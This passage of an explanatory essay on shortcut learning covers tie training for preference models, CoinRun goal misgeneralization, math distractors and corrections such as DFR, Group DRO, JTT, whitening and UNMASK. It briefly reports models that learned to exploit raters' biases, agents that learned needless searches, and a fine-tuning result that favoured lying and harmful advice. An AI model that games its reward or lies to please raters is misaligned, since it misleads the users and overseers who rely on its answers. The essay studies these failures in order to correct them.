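The settings also explain why it failed. Taken at face value, they set the shortcut equal to 6 times the quality, plus noise of 0.15, so the shortcut measures quality with an error of 0.15 / 6 = 0.025. Each causal feature has an error of 1, and averaging all ten reduces the error to about 0.32. When measurements have independent errors, the best estimate weights each one by 1 divided by its squared error, so the shortcut should get about 160 times the weight of the averaged causal features.

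A model that relied on the shortcut was predicting the training labels as well as it could. The experiment is an example of badly measured quality and doesn't show that correlation alone would have had the same effect.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. A coin toss decides which answer is labeled the winner. The training method stays the same.

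Suppose the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher than the shorter one. The loss is 0.13 if the coin favours the longer answer and 2.13 if it favours the shorter one, for an average of 1.13. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 either way. Because this is lower than 1.13, training on ties pushes the two scores closer together. Both answers are equally accurate, so the ties don't directly affect the weight on accuracy.

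In the linear model, this adds to the spurious entries of Σ without adding to μ. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let the spurious features vary k times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, measured by their average squared difference. Under some further conditions, the spurious weights shrink to at most

α / (α + k(1 − α))

of their previous size. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and k = 5, this is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%. The linear simulations matched the formula closely.

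In the neural-network experiment, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Ties made little difference when the training set was small but helped as it grew. More data therefore helped once it included pairs that gave evidence against the shortcut.

The researchers then tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on invented choices between two hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. The descriptions also included details that did not affect the right choice, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees. In training, better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. The table gives the share of correct choices when this pattern continued, when the details were unrelated to quality, and when the pattern was reversed.

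| Training data | Pattern continued | Details unrelated | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties improved results on both altered tests without worsening them on the ordinary one. The model trained with ties did better on reversed details than on unrelated ones, which may be because it still gave the details a small weight. Reversed details would then only weaken the signal from price and distance, while unrelated ones would add noise that sometimes led to the wrong choice.

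The model trained with ties saw more pairs in total, so some of the gain could have come from extra data. A control used the same number of pairs, but its ties were between hotels that differed little in the irrelevant details. Its accuracy on the reversed test was only 77%, so it matters how much the tied hotels differ in those details. The hotels are artificial and the model is small, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real preference data.

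The harder problem in practice is recognising a tie. Raters who prefer long answers will not call a long and a short answer equal when they should. A commenter on the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised a related case, in which nobody can observe quality directly and the best available judgement is how good an answer looks after careful inspection. The reply accepted that ties chosen this way can't take training beyond what careful inspection can detect. They can still reduce the weight the model gives to whatever makes an answer look good at a glance.

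Some ties are also more useful than others, since training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks ties by their predicted effect on spurious reliance. A version that needs less computation ranks them by the gap m between the model's scores for the two answers. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so it is about twelve times as large for a tie with a gap of 2 as for one with a gap of 0.5. In the paper's experiments, training on the selected ties reduced spurious reliance about as much as training on a larger number chosen at random.

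### Quantity and variety

Unlike another ordinary pair, a tie breaks the correlation. An older experiment with a video game shows the same contrast between quantity and variety. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end, though they could still avoid obstacles and monsters.

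The game can generate any number of training levels, but if the coin is always at the end, none of them distinguishes "get the coin" from "go to the end". Placing the coin in a random position in a few per cent of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it.

Such a small share of counterexamples can be enough because the game's rewards contain almost no noise. Suppose a tenant records 1,000 evenings, and the radio disagrees with the lamp on 20 of them. The radio rule is wrong on those 20 evenings and the switch rule is never wrong, so the data strongly favour the switch rule. Now suppose the tenant often misreads B, so that the rule based on the recorded switches is wrong on 100 evenings. The radio rule is still wrong on only 20, so the same 2% of counterexamples is no longer enough to favour the switch rule. Preference data are more like the second case, because people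 disagree about answers and models detect quality imperfectly.

Even with clean data, rare counterexamples may take a long time to affect what a model learns, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised network. More data with the same share of counterexamples gives the learner more steps to learn from them, and a larger share lets it learn more from each step.

### Larger models and reasoning training

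Language models learn from vast amounts of text and still pick up shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) reports that models can treat the grammatical pattern of a question as a sign of its topic. A model that has learned to answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense. This association lowered performance in models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, so increasing model size within that range did not remove the problem.

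Mathematics problems are an earlier example. In school exercises nearly every number matters, so "use every number" is a good shortcut. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements to such problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. One problem asked for a total number of kiwis and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by about 18 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason, and by about 66 for the worst-affected model. All these models are at least two years old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current systems.

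Larger models should do better in some cases, because they can read the right feature more accurately. Suppose a shortcut measures quality with a squared error of 1/4, and a small model reads the right feature with a squared error of 1. Under the earlier weighting rule, the shortcut gets four-fifths of the total weight. If a larger model cuts the squared error on the right feature to 1/16, that feature gets four-fifths instead, although the data haven't changed. The ranking of text features from August 2026 fits this account, because fine-tuning favoured lying and harmful advice more strongly in the larger model than in the small one. But greater size cannot help if the labels reward the shortcut, because a better model will then predict the raters' bias more accurately.

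Reasoning training changes where the labels come from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model works through problems and gets a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is correct, so a rater's taste for long or agreeable answers can't affect the reward.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, report that this kind of training reduces spurious correlations. In one test they replaced a model's written reasoning with random steps, and in another they added a wrong suggestion to the question. Ideally, replacing the reasoning changes the answer and adding the suggestion does not. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, showed this pattern in five of six tasks, and GPT-4, an older model without such training, showed it in two. Training with verifiable rewards strengthened the pattern, while instruction tuning, RLHF and training on another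 model's reasoning weakened it.

Most of the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 came from the test with random reasoning steps, which does not directly test for shortcuts. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 94.6% with its own reasoning and 93.2% with random steps. The researchers classify such a small drop as closer to memorising than reasoning, but a model that ignores nonsense could also be called robust.

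The wrong suggestion is the better test because it should not affect the answer. It had a statistically significant effect on each model in only one task, addition, where it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 99.6% to 97.8%. GPT-4's drop was much larger, but the two models also differ in much besides reasoning training.

Verifiable rewards also don't change the training questions. The agents that made needless web searches were trained with rewards for correct answers, but still learned to search in response to a cue. For one cue, training on a more varied mix of questions prevented this without any change to the reward.

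## Whether a trained model already holds the right variable

Suppose a network trained on the tenant's notebook predicts the lamp from the radio, and the landlord wants to correct it without retraining it from scratch. How much work this takes depends on what the network learned about the switches. It may already have a unit that responds when the switches differ but give that unit too little weight in its final answer. Changing a few weights would then be enough. Or the radio may have predicted the lamp so well that the network never learned to combine the switches, so it has no such unit to reweight. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a shortcut can suppress the right signal in a small network, but finding out how often this happens in larger networks takes experiments.

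### Birds on the wrong background

Many of these experiments use Waterbirds, a 2020 dataset of pictures that each show a landbird or a waterbird against a background of land or water. The background usually matches the bird. The combinations of bird and background make four groups, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

An example shows why researchers use this measure. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, 100 of which have a mismatched background. One model uses only the background to classify them, while another uses only the bird and is right 80% of the time in every group.

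| Group | Pictures | Model using the background | Model using the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 100% | 80% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 100% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Average of the four groups | | 50% | 80% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 80% |

The background model has the higher overall accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy of zero reveals the shortcut, but calculating that figure requires a background label for every test picture. Worst-group accuracy is also imprecise when groups are small. For a group of 50 pictures with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points.

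### Retraining the last layer

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a light correction called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It retrains only a network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers supply. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Assemble a smaller set with the same number of examples from each group, preferably examples the network has not seen.
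3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Train the last layer on the balanced set.

Suppose the earlier layers supply two features, each +1 or −1. One indicates the kind of bird and is right 80% of the time. The other indicates the background, which matches the bird 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, logistic regression gives a feature that is right with probability p the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

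The weights are 1.39 for the bird and 2.20 for the background, so the background determines the prediction whenever the two conflict, as in the table's background model. In a balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its weight is log 1 = 0. Retraining the last layer therefore turns the background model into the bird model without changing any other layer. Training on ties works similarly for preference data, because it also adds examples in which the spurious feature predicts nothing.

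If DFR works, that is good evidence that the network already held the relevant feature. The last layer can only recombine the features it receives, so if none of them carried information about the bird, accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, DFR matched the best methods of the time using a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set.

But the feature may not have come from the biased data. The Waterbirds experiments in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) started from a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs. Such a network may represent many features of birds before it is trained on any misleading backgrounds. Recovering those features afterward shows that they survived the biased training, which is easier than learning them from it.

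A network can also learn a feature poorly. Suppose its bird feature is right 80% of the time, but training without misleading backgrounds would have produced one that was right 95% of the time. The shortcut has then made the feature itself less accurate, and DFR would recover only the 80% feature because it retrains just the last layer.

Results on text are mixed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied DFR to BERT, an older language model, on two tasks. On detecting abusive comments, where mentions of some groups of people are associated with abuse, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. On judging how two sentences are related, as in SNLI, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

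A heavier method, which trained the network alongside a simple model of the shortcuts, did better on the sentence task, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed so that counting shared words fails. This suggests that the right feature was not available to BERT's last layer, though the information needed to compute it may have been. In the lamp example, a network could pass the positions of both switches to its last layer, but no weighted sum of the two positions gives the right answer for all four combinations, so an earlier layer has to combine them.

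### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Before DFR, the main corrections changed how the whole network was trained. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the version that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, each training step uses every group but gives more weight to those with higher losses so far. Somebody must therefore know what the spurious feature is and record it for every training and validation example.

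This method can fail when a large network memorises the few mismatched pictures. Every group then has a low training loss, but the network still classifies new pictures by their background. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early and strongly penalised large weights. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 examples as for a group of 392.

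Just Train Twice (JTT), published by Evan Liu and colleagues in 2021, needs no group labels for the training examples. It trains a weaker model first, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training the final model. This relies on the first model's errors being mostly cases where the shortcut fails. If the 1,000 pictures in the table were training data, the background model would get exactly the 100 mismatched ones wrong. If each of these were counted nine times, the background would predict the right label only half the time.

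JTT's assumption fails if many of the errors have another cause. For example, a mislabelled picture can count as an error, and JTT would give it extra weight. JTT also needs enough errors to work with, so Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their test on comments, where BERT's error rate was only about 3%. On the sentence task, JTT lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, which BERT was not trained on, from 80.1% to 75.4%. Holstege and colleagues point out that some methods, including JTT, need no group labels for training but still need them for validation.

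Both methods now serve mostly as baselines for newer ones. Delzer and Bender report that researchers often still consider Group DRO state of the art, but that independent benchmarks of such corrections have given mixed results. In some, ordinary training did at least as well as the leading corrections.

### Five corrections with very little data

In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared DFR and Group DRO with three newer methods that use explanations of a network's decisions.

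- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that separates images with the spurious cue from images without it. It then moves every image to the same position along that direction, so the cue no longer distinguishes them.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but leaves the activations alone. It retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits an image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the image really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the edited image joins the training data under its original label.

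The researchers used nine datasets, including faces with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling, and tissue slides whose tint depended on the hospital. Eight had only 800 training images each. The smallest groups in these eight had eight training images and two validation images, so when the researchers chose between versions of a model, the measured accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The ninth dataset, a real set of ovarian follicle images, was less unbalanced.

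The table averages the published results over all nine datasets. For the methods that need group labels, it uses the true ones.

| Correction | Help it needs | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
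| CFKD | a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, supplied information the other methods lacked. CFKD failed on one version of the tissue slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not work out why. RR-ClArC failed on the same slides and was very sensitive to its settings. P-ClArC and Group DRO gave smaller gains but raised the group average on every dataset.

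DFR's poor result may reflect how little data it had to learn from, rather than a failure of the networks to learn the relevant features. Such a failure was more plausible here because these networks started from random weights, unlike the one pretrained on ImageNet. But on most of the datasets, DFR's balanced set was only 32 images taken from the training data. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before the correction began, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved. On the follicle images, DFR had 372 examples, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly at the start. There DFR raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

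CFKD provides stronger evidence, because Delzer and Bender's version also retrained only the last layer. In one dataset, the model had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the misleading cue. Starting from the same network, DFR reached a group average of 52.1% and CFKD reached 94.5%. On one version of the smiling faces, DFR reached 57.5% and CFKD reached 79.6%. The earlier layers must have carried much of the relevant information, and DFR lacked the examples to use it. Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR may have failed on the squares because it can change only the last layer, but CFKD succeeded there under the same restriction.

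The squares are so simple that layers might pass on their brightness without having learned to pick it out. The faces are better evidence of learning, since recognising a smile takes more processing.

### Separating the features inside a network

A correction that removes a spurious feature works best if the network stores that feature separately from the relevant one. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured how strongly each neuron depended on spurious features in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They found that the networks separated these features only partly, to a degree that varied with the architecture, and concluded that the assumptions behind existing corrections are incomplete.

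Partial separation is a problem for P-ClArC. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the bird and background directions in a network's activations is 0.6. Removing the background direction also removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance along the bird direction. It may still be possible to classify the birds, but the signal is weaker relative to any noise.

Holstege and colleagues found a way to reduce reliance on spurious features without identifying them. They fitted a linear classifier to the final features of a frozen network. Such classifiers usually have a penalty on squared weights, so they favour larger features, like the linear model described earlier. If a direction has variance λ and contributes an effect of size v to the score, its penalty is proportional to

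v² / λ.

A direction with variance 100 incurs a hundredth of the penalty of a direction with variance 1 for the same effect. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The classifier used the same frozen features and no group labels, so the improvement is further evidence that the network already held information about the birds. Whitening also helped on a hair-colour recognition task, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a sentence task where the spurious cue is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature, and that a model may need it to do the task.

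Whitening cannot tell which feature is spurious. Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data with a relevant feature, a spurious feature of any size and many noisy inputs. After whitening, the contributions of the two features to the score approach

relevant: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)
spurious: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each feature, relative to its size, and ρ is the correlation between the spurious cue and the label. The size of the spurious feature has dropped out. With σ = 0.1 and a cue that matches the label 90% of the time (ρ = 0.8), the contributions are 0.97 and 0.02. But as the match approaches 100%, both approach 0.50. The relevant feature wins only when it predicts better, so whitening would not help a tenant whose radio had always matched the lamp.

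### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Most corrections require someone to identify the spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that changing a model's inputs is a direct way to study its behaviour, but that deciding what to change generally takes knowledge of the field.

Delzer and Bender tried to find the cues automatically with a method called SpRAy. It makes a heatmap for each image, showing which parts influenced the network's decision, and then groups similar heatmaps. A group of faces whose heatmaps highlight the watermark would reveal that shortcut. SpRAy produced usable labels on only five of the nine datasets, and usually only after the researchers marked the clusters by hand. On one set of tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar covering part of some pictures instead of by the hospital's tint. The bar appeared in only one class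 of the sample, so it may have been a second, unplanned shortcut.

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, searches for cues in text. It first shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. UNMASK runs these programs on labelled examples and keeps the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, "never" passes easily, since the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it is present.

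An association in the data does not show that a trained classifier uses the cue, so UNMASK next looks at counterexamples. These are training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, such as a sentence pair with "never" that is not a contradiction. If the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often on these than on examples without the cue, UNMASK keeps the cue on the list. This screening can still mislead, because sentences with "never" may also be shorter and the classifier may be responding to their length.

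The last step is therefore a counterfactual test. A language model rewrites an example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. The original program checks that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. UNMASK then measures

change = P(suspect label | edited text) − P(suspect label | original text).

It counts a cue as exploited if the probability falls by more than a set threshold on average and the fall is statistically significant.

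Ten cues from MNLI remained after the statistical stage. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. One cue was a pair of opposed absolutes, such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. It multiplied the odds of its label by 10, but the edits did not confirm that either model relied on it. So the strength of a correlation in the training data is a poor guide to whether a particular model uses it.

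UNMASK also found cues in film reviews, but none of the 13 it could test had a significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words of praise or blame are not spurious, because they are part of what the task measures. This explains why the words correlate with the label, but not why they had no significant effect, since a classifier should respond to them. The edits had to preserve the label, so perhaps they replaced one word of praise with another. If so, the result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but not how much it relied on such words in general.

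### Reading a feature and changing it

Researchers also use probes to look for features inside a model. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, warn that such tests flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome. Suppose a network has learned only the radio, and the radio matched the lamp on every recorded evening. A probe trained on those evenings to detect "the switches differ" can be right every time by using the radio's signal. The landlord might then wrongly conclude that the network holds the right variable.

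Testing the probe on evenings when the radio and the lamp disagree would expose this mistake. But even if the probe passes this test, it shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use it, just as the background model in the bird example did not use a feature that was right 80% of the time. We can test whether the network uses the switches by changing them and checking whether its answer changes.

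The test is reliable only if the edit changes one property and nothing else. The tenant can flip a switch without touching the radio, but it is hard to edit a sentence so cleanly. Removing "never" may also alter the sentence's length, tone or meaning, and any of these could change the classifier's answer. When an example contained several cues, UNMASK usually removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributed.

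Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. If each of the other six lowered the probability of the suspect label by 50 points, they alone would lower the average by 3 points, which is UNMASK's threshold. Changed labels could therefore explain an effect near the threshold, but not a large one. One way to check the smaller effects would be to make edits of similar size that leave the cue in place and measure how much the answer changes.

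UNMASK also finds only cues that a short program can detect, which excludes differences of topic or style. Within that limit, its cues can replace hand-made group labels. DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on comments to 71.8% using groups that UNMASK had found, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported using hand-made labels.

### When the input lacks the variable

All these corrections change how a model uses its inputs, so none can restore a variable missing from them. In the notebook with no column for switch B, comparing switch A with the radio gave the right answer 90% of the time. If the landlord balances the data so that the radio matches B only half the time, the model will learn to ignore the radio, and its accuracy will fall to 50%.

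The radio was a proxy, and the correction has removed it without adding the variable it stood for. The landlord would have to go into the corridor and start recording B. Retraining more layers or having a teacher edit the existing columns would not help.
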